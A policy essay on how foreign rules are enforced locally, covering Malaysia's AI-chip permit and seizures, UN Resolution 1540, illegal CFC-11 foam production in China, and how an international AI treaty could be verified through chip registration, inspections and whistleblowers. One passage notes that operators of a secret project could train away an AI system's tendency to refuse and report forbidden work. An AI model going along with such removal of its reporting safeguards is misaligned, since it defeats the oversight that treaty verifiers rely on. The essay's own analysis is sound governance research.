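An application for the Malaysian permit must include a re-export licence from the country where the chips originated and a classification from the manufacturer. For American chips, this gives Washington an effective veto, because a trader cannot complete the application if the US Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) refuses the licence. If BIS tightens its licensing policy, fewer traders will qualify for the permit without any change to Malaysia's rule.

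Customs officers have enforced the requirement at Kuala Lumpur's airport, where they seized 72 servers in June 2026 and 30 in October, as described earlier. Both shipments were in the airport's free trade zone without the necessary permit. According to Fortune, officials linked the October shipment to a syndicate behind five smuggling attempts and called in a Malaysian company that had handled it. Police had opened a wider investigation in April 2025, before the permit rule existed, and the home minister still described it as very complex in The Straits Times' *Malaysia probing alleged Nvidia AI chip diversion since April 2025* (2026). No prosecution for breaching the permit rule seems to have become public by early December 2026.

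The two seizures were worth about $25 million. The unexplained gap between Chinese and Malaysian trade figures averaged $1.6 billion a year in 2024 and 2025. If a tenth of that gap was smuggling, and smuggling continued at the same rate in 2026, customs officers caught about 16 percent of the smuggled goods by value. They caught less than 2 percent if the whole gap was smuggling. Comparing the monthly gap before and after July 2025 would be a better test of whether the rule changed trade, although smugglers may also have moved to other countries.

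Malaysian officials lack basic information about the chips. Teoh (2026) explains in *Malaysia says it is working with S’pore, US to curb chip smuggling* that Malaysia requires no licence to import them and that data centres need not disclose their end users. People in the industry estimated that about half of the country's data-centre capacity served Chinese customers, who could use the chips without moving them. On 1 December the trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, told parliament that Malaysia had asked the United States for a list of importers. He said officials could not enforce the American rules without knowing who they were, according to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026). Malaysia could collect the names itself by requiring import licences, but that might put off investors.

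The Malaysian government's public reasons are mostly about trade. Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim said that Malaysia would enforce its export laws to protect its semiconductor trade with the United States, but would not accept conditions that kept Chinese companies from investing. Fortune (2025) reported that China had already objected in 2025 to "any act of coercing other countries" into limiting their cooperation with it.

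Adopting the rule did not protect Malaysia from the American licence requirement of November 2026. Malaysia then said it would tell all 117 approved data-centre projects to comply, according to Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026). But by 6 December Anwar was calling the restrictions worrying and seeking a common position with Singapore and other neighbours (Malaysiakini, *Johari, Amir to assess impact of US chip export restrictions*, 2026). A government that adopts a foreign rule to keep access has less reason to enforce it if that access shrinks anyway.

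### Legislation by the Security Council

Malaysia has also given a legal reason for the permit that does not depend on the United States. In a notice published by the WTO (2026), it cites United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, adopted unanimously on 28 April 2004. The resolution came soon after investigators exposed the network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, which had sold nuclear technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. A Malaysian factory had made centrifuge parts for Libya, apparently believing they were for the oil and gas industry.

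Before UN Security Council Resolution 1540, treaties mostly restricted what states did with nuclear, chemical and biological weapons and left gaps about private dealers. The resolution requires every state to pass and enforce laws that forbid non-state actors to make, acquire, possess, transport, transfer or use these weapons. States must also secure related materials and control their export and transit. Because the Council acted under Chapter VII of the UN Charter, the duty binds all UN members, including those that had no vote on it.

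Several governments objected to this way of making law. India told the Council that it would not accept norms prescribed from outside on matters for its parliament. Pakistan, then a member of the Council, argued that a body of 15 states, five of them with vetoes, should not legislate for the rest. Indonesia said such duties should come from treaties that states join voluntarily. The duties were also unequal in practice, because the five permanent members kept their nuclear weapons.

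Supporters replied that a treaty could take years, that terrorists might act sooner, and that the resolution lets each state write its own laws. Pakistan voted for it in the end and passed an export control act later in 2004. India passed its law on weapons of mass destruction in 2005. Both had other reasons to act, since Pakistan needed to repair its reputation after the Khan affair and India wanted nuclear cooperation with the United States. Malaysia did not pass its Strategic Trade Act until 2010.

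By late 2022, 185 of the UN's 193 members had reported to the committee that oversees the resolution. The committee mainly records which laws each state has. It cannot penalise a state that leaves them unused, and nobody publishes conviction figures comparable to the OECD's. The resolution therefore shows that the Council can get statutes passed quickly in countries that dispute its right to demand them, but there is much less evidence that customs officers and prosecutors use those statutes.

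### Banned foam in eastern China

Governments had fully consented to the rule on CFC-11, a gas that factories used to make insulating foam. CFC-11 destroys ozone, the gas in the upper atmosphere that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out CFC-11, gave developing countries later deadlines, and restricted trade with states that did not join. China joined in 1991. Richer members paid it about $150 million to close its CFC factories, and it ended nearly all legal production in 2007, ahead of the 2010 deadline.

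The atmosphere breaks CFC-11 down slowly, so scientists can estimate emissions from how fast the amount in the air falls. Suppose the air contains 5 million tonnes of a gas and 2 percent of it breaks down each year. Without new emissions, the total would fall by 100,000 tonnes that year. If it falls by only 40,000, about 60,000 tonnes must have entered the air. Some emissions are normal because old foam leaks for decades, but they should decline over time.

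In May 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that the decline in atmospheric CFC-11 had slowed by about half after 2012. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25 percent. The difference in concentration between the northern and southern hemispheres had also grown, which pointed to a source in the north, and measurements of air reaching Hawaii suggested the source was in eastern Asia. They thought the likely cause was new, unreported production.

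Reporters and campaigners then found factories using CFC-11, which was cheaper than the legal substitute. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 companies in ten Chinese provinces had admitted using it. A refrigerator maker in Shandong told the New York Times that nobody had told him until the previous year that it harmed the atmosphere, and nobody had come to check what he used, so he had thought it was all right. One man's excuse is weak evidence about an industry, but it suggests how little China's 1991 promise might mean to a factory owner 25 years later.

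Measuring stations on the islands of Jeju in South Korea and Hateruma in Japan provided firmer evidence about the source. Matthew Rigby and colleagues (2019) compared spikes in CFC-11 there with computer models of where the air had been in the preceding days. They found that emissions from eastern China were about 7,000 tonnes a year higher in 2014–17 than in 2008–12, mainly from Shandong and Hebei provinces. This explained roughly half of the global increase. The stations could not detect emissions from western China or most other parts of the world, so the source of the rest remained unknown.

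The conduct was already illegal in China, so the government needed no new ban. It inspected more than a thousand companies, closed illegal production sites, and improved its testing of foam and raw materials. In 2020 a court in Zhejiang province fined a foam company and sentenced its head to ten months in prison, in what officials called the first criminal case of this kind. Sunyoung Park and colleagues (2021) found that annual emissions from eastern China fell by about 10,000 tonnes from their 2014–17 level, to about 5,000 tonnes in 2019, slightly below their level before the increase.

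Park and colleagues said only that action by China's government and industry may explain the fall. The timing supports that explanation, because emissions fell soon after the reports and inspections. Changes in the price of the legal substitute might also have contributed. The authorities found far less illegal CFC-11 than the measured emissions implied, so they probably deterred many producers they never caught.

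### Consent, reciprocity and local enforcement

The Chinese government's consent to the protocol did not stop the foam makers, but it probably made the problem much easier to solve. Foreign scientists could ask China to enforce a rule that it had accepted and been paid to carry out, and Chinese inspectors could enter factories that no foreign official could have searched. If China had rejected the protocol, the same measurements would have led to a dispute about whether it had done anything wrong.

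Malaysia can also send its own officers into the free trade zone, but it lacks a comparable bargain. The United States promised it no lasting access to chips in return for the permit, and Malaysia has no say when Washington changes the licensing policy on which the permit depends. The bribery convention imposes the same duties on all its members, but a government may still help its exporters win contracts over foreign rivals by ignoring their bribes. Reciprocity helps explain why governments signed, but it took reviews by other members and the threat of American prosecution to make them enforce the ban.

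Outsiders' ability to detect violations may matter as much as consent or reciprocity. Stations in South Korea and Japan could measure Chinese emissions without China's permission. Other countries cannot measure bribery remotely, so a country that convicts nobody can claim that its companies are honest. The foam case was also unusually favourable because a legal substitute existed and switching was fairly cheap, whereas a Shenzhen buyer who wants a B300 has no equally good legal alternative.

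None of these cases clearly shows that local people came to see a foreign rule as legitimate because local law adopted it. Researchers could test this by asking the same factory managers, traders or sales staff about a rule shortly before their country adopts it and again some years later, and comparing their answers with those of similar people in a country that did not adopt it. They should also ask whether people would report a colleague for breaking the rule, since someone may call a rule fair and still not report a colleague who breaks it.

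## International AI safety agreements and the people who must carry them out

Governments would sign an international limit on AI development, but data-centre managers, chip dealers, engineers and researchers would have to carry it out. Many of them would probably see it as something foreigners had pressed on their country. How they would respond can only be inferred, because no binding international limit is in force.

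### What governments have agreed so far

American and Chinese officials met in Geneva in May 2024 to discuss AI, and that November Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. AI returned to the agenda when President Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. Stan (2026) reported in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that he and Xi talked about guardrails but signed nothing. Fudan University (2026) credited the visit with moving AI into "a more pragmatic framework for bilateral strategic dialogue", but US-based specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure that the new channels would achieve much.

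The next summit took place in Washington in late September. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reported that the two governments had just held a dialogue on AI. They also agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. But the US trade representative said there were "no specific new AI developments", and Trump said he would leave AI regulation "exactly where it is" (Mills, 2026, *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement*).

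On 19 November the presidents met again in Shenzhen. They agreed on "minimum guardrails" for AI and discussed superintelligence without defining it, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). They remained far apart, as the headline of Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) shows. The next day the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said they had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Udinmwen (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how that would work.

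None of this determines which models a company may train. The incident channel comes closest to creating a duty for anyone outside government. For a warning about a company's model to reach a rival government, an engineer has to notice something dangerous and tell a manager, the company has to tell its own government, and that government has to pass the warning on. If no law requires the company to report, the channel will carry only what the company chooses to disclose.

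Other countries' existing laws would do little to help implement a treaty. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found that the twenty jurisdictions' laws cover similar topics in very different legal forms. Only the European Union and South Korea combine a definition of the models they regulate with a numerical trigger. A treaty that limited the computing power used in training would therefore probably need new legislation in most of the other eighteen.

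### Three designs for an agreement

In *International Governance of Civilian AI* (2023), Robert Trager and colleagues proposed certifying countries instead of companies. An international organisation would set minimum standards, each country's regulator would apply them to local developers, and the organisation would audit the regulator. Members would refuse to import goods from uncertified countries if AI was used to make them, and could refuse to export AI chips to those countries.

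Aviation offers a partial precedent for using market access to enforce international AI safety rules. In May 2021 the US aviation authority found that Mexico's regulator fell short of international standards and stopped Mexican airlines from adding flights to the United States. Mexico changed its aviation law and regained its rating in September 2023. The case suggests that an audit can change local law when market access depends on the result. But Mexican pilots and passengers already wanted safe aircraft, so the case is weak evidence that this approach would work for a rule that local people reject.

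The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American nonprofit that regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has proposed a much stricter design. A draft treaty from 2023, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, had proposed a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) worked out the details for MIRI in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. Under their agreement, the United States and China would lead a coalition that halts progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades.

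Their draft measures training in floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps that chips perform. It bans training runs above 10^24 operations and requires approval for runs above 10^22. Any group of chips with more computing power than 16 H100s must be in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s running at half their maximum speed perform about 1.6 × 10^16 low-precision operations a second, so they need

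10^22 ÷ (1.6 × 10^16) ≈ 630,000 seconds

or about a week, to reach the first threshold. They need two years to reach the second. Someone who stays below the chip limit can therefore train small models freely but would find it impractical to train a forbidden one.

Better algorithms would weaken this protection. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^24 operations to train today would take 10^22 in a little over four years, and 16 H100s can do that many in a week. This is why the draft also bans research that would make training much more efficient.

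*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) focuses on how states could check each other's compliance with whatever rules they choose. It describes six layers of verification, each meant to provide evidence of a violation even if the others fail. Three rely on hardware: security features inside the chips, devices that read the data passing between chips, and sensors that measure things like power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Engineers must still solve hard problems before states could trust the hardware. States could start on the other three layers much sooner, but Baker and colleagues call the effectiveness of these layers unclear, because it depends on how many people know of a violation and how loyal those people are.

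### What each duty asks of people

The table lists the main duties in these proposals. The last column is inferred from sanctions, export controls and older arms control, not from evidence about AI agreements.

| Duty | Who must act | Domestic law needed | If those people reject the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limits on training | Developers, data-centre operators | A ban, a licensing system, penalties | Probably works for large companies, poorly for hidden or state-backed projects |
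| Chip registration | Chip owners, dealers, customs officers | A duty to declare, access to sales records, compensation | Works for large data centres, poorly for single servers |
| Inspection | Site managers, local officials | A right of entry, protection for trade secrets | Works if the government insists, though staff can delay or conceal |
| Reporting | Compliance staff, anyone who sees a violation | A duty to report, protection from reprisals, exceptions to secrecy laws | Companies file the required forms, but few people volunteer information |
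| Research bans | Researchers, universities, publishers | A list of forbidden topics, an agency, penalties | Probably works worst, because research can need few people and little equipment |

A large developer would probably respect a limit on training even if its managers thought the limit absurd, because it needs big data centres that are visible to satellites and usually has foreign customers and suppliers to lose. A laboratory that sells only at home, and whose government wants it to continue, has much less reason to comply.

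Under the MIRI draft, any training run between the two thresholds needs written approval from an American and a Chinese inspector on site, whatever the country. A Brazilian university would need both signatures to train a mid-sized language model in São Paulo. Its staff might accept the agreement's aim but still resent that procedure.

Chip registration would be hardest to enforce in places where the chip trade is now legal. A server with eight B200 chips has more computing power than 16 H100s, so anyone who owns even one such server would have to declare it. Satellites can't help find it. Scher and colleagues expect authorities to find clusters this small through sales records, sting operations and informants, and allow two years for the search.

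A Chinese owner who bought the server lawfully would also have good reason not to declare it. The register would include serial numbers, and the coalition's technical body would pass everything it received to the United States, so a declaration could show American prosecutors which supplier broke export law. An amnesty for past sales would remove much of this fear, though it would let smugglers keep their profits. Compensation could also help, but few owners who had paid several times the factory price in Shenzhen would be tempted by an offer of the factory price. The draft reduces the loss by letting owners keep their chips and use them remotely for permitted work.

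Inspectors need a local law that lets them in, and that law may allow less than the treaty requires. Scher and colleagues cite the American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent. That law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security, and forbids inspectors to take samples out of the country. The MIRI draft has a similar weakness, because a surprise inspection of a suspected site requires the consent of every member of the executive council, which at first consists of the United States and China. Either could veto an inspection of itself, although the other would probably treat the veto as a sign of guilt.

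Local judges also affect what a treaty means in practice. In 2014 the US Supreme Court threw out the conviction of Carol Anne Bond, who had spread irritant chemicals on a rival's car, door knob and mailbox. Prosecutors had charged her under the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. The court held that Congress had not clearly meant the law to cover an ordinary local assault. A judge who sees an AI treaty as foreign interference could read the law implementing it just as narrowly in a more important case.

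Researchers would have the easiest time evading a rule they reject. In 1991 the American programmer Phil Zimmermann released PGP, free software that encrypts email. It soon spread abroad, although the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export. Prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years and brought no charges. Many programmers thought the export rule was wrong, and MIT Press got around it by publishing the source code as a book, which anyone abroad could scan.

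Biologists who met at Asilomar in California in 1975 agreed to forbid certain dangerous experiments with recombinant DNA. They had warned of the dangers themselves and helped to write the limits. But they gave up only a few kinds of experiment, whereas many AI researchers would have to give up their speciality.

MIRI's draft would require each country to create or empower an agency that knows the researchers working near the forbidden topics and can penalise violations. Scher and colleagues also point to a centre that paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work. They estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Paying each one $500,000 to work on something else would cost $2.5 billion a year, little compared with what the industry spends on chips. But money would not persuade someone who wants to be the first to build a superintelligence.

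### Inspection by the people

Insiders may be the only people who know about a small server or a secret research group. Planners of nuclear disarmament faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when a factory could hide a few missiles from any inspector. *Inspection for Disarmament* (1958), edited by the industrial engineer Seymour Melman of Columbia University, proposed "inspection by the people". Governments would announce the treaty widely and make it each citizen's duty to report violations to an international inspectorate. A government planning to cheat would then risk being reported by any technician it employed.

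The sociologist William Evan tested the idea with opinion polls in the United States, Britain, France, West Germany, India and Japan. The polls asked whether people favoured an inspectorate, whether everyone should have a duty to report secret weapons work, and whether they would report such work in their own country. In most of the six countries, a majority said they would report it.

That result is encouraging but weak. Answering a pollster carries no risk, very few respondents could ever have learned of a secret bomb, and nobody polled people in the Soviet Union. The question also described a ban that applied to every nation, and people might have answered differently about a rule that foreigners imposed on their country alone.

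Melman's book included a chapter on Germany after the First World War, which offers evidence about an imposed rule. The Treaty of Versailles limited Germany's army and banned the country from having an air force. The treaty was binding in German law, but most Germans hated it. In 1929 Carl von Ossietzky's magazine published an article revealing secret work on military aircraft. A German court convicted him of treason and espionage in 1931 and sentenced him to 18 months in prison. He won the Nobel Peace Prize for 1935. Germany's legal duty to follow the treaty did not protect Ossietzky when he exposed a violation, because the judges cared more about the state's secrets.

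Having many insiders does not guarantee a leak. The Soviet Union joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and then expanded a secret programme that employed tens of thousands of people. Western governments understood its scale only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989. Many of the staff knew only their own part of the work, and all of them lived in a police state. Another reason for their silence comes from Ken Alibek, who helped run the programme and later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he visited their former weapons sites in 1991. He left the programme soon afterwards and moved to the United States.

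Some insiders act on conviction even when the penalties are severe. The physicist Theodore Hall gave the Soviet Union atomic secrets from Los Alamos because he feared an American monopoly. Mordechai Vanunu, a technician, told a British newspaper about Israel's nuclear weapons in 1986. Israeli agents kidnapped him in Rome, and he spent 18 years in prison. These cases suggest that w, the chance that one insider reports, is rarely zero in a large project, but they are too few and unusual to provide an estimate of w.

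### AI whistleblowers and the law that protects them

People inside AI companies have already gone public with their concerns. OpenAI required departing employees to promise never to criticise the company or risk losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, refused to sign. OpenAI dropped the requirement after the press reported it in 2024. That June, thirteen current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind called for a right to warn the public. They pointed out that whistleblower laws mostly protect people who report illegal conduct, while many of the dangers they worried about were legal.

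An international agreement could partly close the gap in whistleblower protection, since existing laws may cover an engineer who reports an excessive training run once implementing legislation makes the run illegal. Some newer laws already go further. California's AI safety law, which took effect in January 2026, protects certain safety staff at large developers who report catastrophic dangers. Scher and colleagues note that the EU AI Act extends the EU's general whistleblower protections to people who report breaches of the act. The employees who have spoken out mostly worked in places where they could talk to the press and find another job, so their example is weak evidence of how engineers in a secretive state laboratory would act.

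Rewards can motivate people to report violations even if they have no strong feelings about the rule. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays informants between 10 and 30 percent of the penalties their information helps it collect. Baker and colleagues report that it awarded $600 million in 2023, which at the 30 percent maximum implies at least $2 billion in penalties. An AI agreement could not copy this directly because there may be no fine to share when a government is the violator, so members would need to pay into a fund in advance. Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when investigators can confirm an allegation, since rewards also attract false ones. Scher and colleagues warn that rewards may look like payment for betraying one's country.

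The number of possible informants varies widely. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to its GPT-4 model, and Google DeepMind listed 1,254 for Gemini. If each person has a 0.2 percent chance of reporting, the formula used earlier gives a 44 percent chance of at least one report among 287 people and a 92 percent chance among 1,254. A government could instead choose 30 loyal people, each with a 0.02 percent chance of reporting, which would lower the chance of at least one report to 0.6 percent.

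AI systems are also taking over work that used to require human engineers, so fewer people would know about a secret project. Baker and colleagues suggest that states could require AI systems doing this work to refuse forbidden tasks and report them. Such a system would have no national loyalty unless someone trained it to have one. The people running the project could remove its tendency to refuse and report, but at least one of them would have to know why it was being removed.

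### Where telling foreigners is a crime

An insider who reports to an international body may break the law at home. Chinese criminal law punishes people who unlawfully give state secrets or intelligence to organisations abroad, usually with five to ten years in prison and in the worst cases with life. In the United States, taking trade secrets to benefit a foreign government carries up to 15 years in prison. American law protects people who disclose trade secrets in confidence to a lawyer or an American official to report a crime, but it doesn't mention foreign or international inspectors.

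An American engineer who gave Chinese inspectors a record of an illegal training run might go to prison under American secrecy laws, even though the run itself violated American law. MIRI's draft agreement would forbid members to prosecute whistleblowers, void any contract that silences them, and require members to offer them and their families asylum. But each member would have to change its secrecy laws to comply, and asylum would do little for someone who cannot leave the country. A country that distrusts the agreement could also enact these protections and then charge the engineer with a different crime.

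An insider who reports to a local regulator avoids much of the danger, because they break no secrecy law and can hardly look like a foreign agent. Local reporting suits cases where a company is cheating and its government wants to know. But if the government itself runs the secret project, the regulator may hand the report to the people accused in it.

For that case, Baker and colleagues describe a way to make contact with foreign inspectors routine. The inspectors control a secure building near the company's offices, and the company regularly sends its relevant employees there. Each employee uses a screen to read what the company has declared about their work. A company representative is in the room but can't see the screen. The employee can tell the inspectors whether the declaration is true, without handing over any code. Every visit lasts the same time, so if 300 people go each year,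 the company can't tell from the visits which of them reported something.

The method protects the reporter's identity better than a hotline would, since a government can watch who uses a hotline. But it works only if somebody wants to speak, and an engineer who thinks the agreement exists to hold back their country can simply confirm a false declaration. The government can also choose to send only people it trusts, although any impostor in the group could reveal the deception.

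### Design choices and their costs

Reciprocal duties may do the most to change insiders' minds. Alibek was loyal partly because he believed the other side was cheating, and his inspection visit let him see that it had stopped. Chinese engineers might likewise view a limit more favourably if Chinese inspectors were working in Californian data centres. However, each side would have to let a rival into its most valuable facilities. Reciprocity between two powers also does little for other countries. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could amend the agreement for all members, while the other members could recommend changes but not vote on them. India and Pakistan objected to Resolution 1540 on similar grounds.

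The same limit can seem less foreign when a local regulator enforces it. A Korean company that applies to a Korean agency can argue with it in Korean and appeal to a Korean court. Trager's design benefits from this because the international organisation deals only with the agency. But an agency close to its national champions may treat them leniently, as governments did with exporters who paid bribes. The auditors must then be willing to withdraw a country's certificate, which will be hard if the country is powerful.

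Acemoglu and Jackson's work on gradual laws suggests lowering a limit in small steps, but a slowly falling limit on computing power may not restrain AI training. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and the limit halves each year, the most capable permitted model still gains 1.5 times as much effective computing power annually. The limit would have to fall to a third of its level each year to hold ability constant. Gradual tightening is therefore better suited to other duties, such as registering computing clusters. MIRI's draft starts with the largest clusters and works down to the small ones, though Scher and colleagues concede that this order also gives owners of small clusters time to hide them.

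Exemptions keep people supportive of a rule by allowing work they value. The MIRI draft allows exemptions for uses including medicine, self-driving vehicles and safety testing. Hospital staff who can keep using their diagnostic model have less reason to resent the agreement. But a developer may describe a general model as a medical one, so someone has to examine each application for an exemption. Judging from humanitarian trade under sanctions, companies may also over-comply and abandon exempt work.

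Hardware checks depend less on goodwill than any of these, but people still have to install the sensors and accept what is inside them. Chinese regulators, who were wary even of Nvidia's H20 chip, would probably be more suspicious of a device designed to report on its owner. Baker and colleagues propose simple, open designs that both sides examine, with random samples taken apart. They think a strict system could need millions of devices, one for every data-centre chip.

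Trade penalties can push reluctant governments to join an agreement. The Montreal Protocol restricts trade with countries that stay out, and MIRI's draft does the same, with a presumption against selling them AI chips. The penalties would work better on countries that need foreign chips than on one that makes its own. They would also hurt people who had no say in their government's decision. Judging from Malaysia's experience, enforcement may also weaken if the chip supply declines.

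### Is there time to build consent?

Scher and colleagues argue that delay is dangerous because chips spread to more places, algorithms improve, and states may build secret data centres. If a disaster could be only a few years away, waiting for traders and engineers in dozens of countries to accept a limit might mean acting too late. Governments have often imposed urgent rules before the public accepted them, and sometimes the public never did. On this view, the designers of an agreement should rely on force and hardware and treat local legitimacy as desirable but not essential.

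Trustworthy hardware takes the longest to develop. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate of two to five years for chip mechanisms that could resist a capable state trying to cheat covertly. Until then, their plan depends on inspectors, interviews and whistleblowers, so an agreement made in a hurry would rely more on local people's cooperation than one made slowly. Force has limits too, because a military strike can destroy a data centre only after someone has found it.

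Not every agreement needs wide consent at the start. The first task under MIRI's draft is to monitor clusters of more than 10,000 H100-equivalents, which belong to relatively few companies and are hard to hide. Governments can do this quickly even if the owners object. They could use the following months to set up local regulators, grant an amnesty for smuggled chips and change their secrecy laws before searching for individual servers.

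Scher and colleagues also expect that states would adopt such an agreement only if alarm about AI were already widespread, in which case whistleblowers would come forward. That is plausible for the public as a whole, but a government running a secret project would choose staff who were not alarmed, or who feared a rival's superintelligence more than their own. Knowing that the rival has really stopped may matter more to those people.
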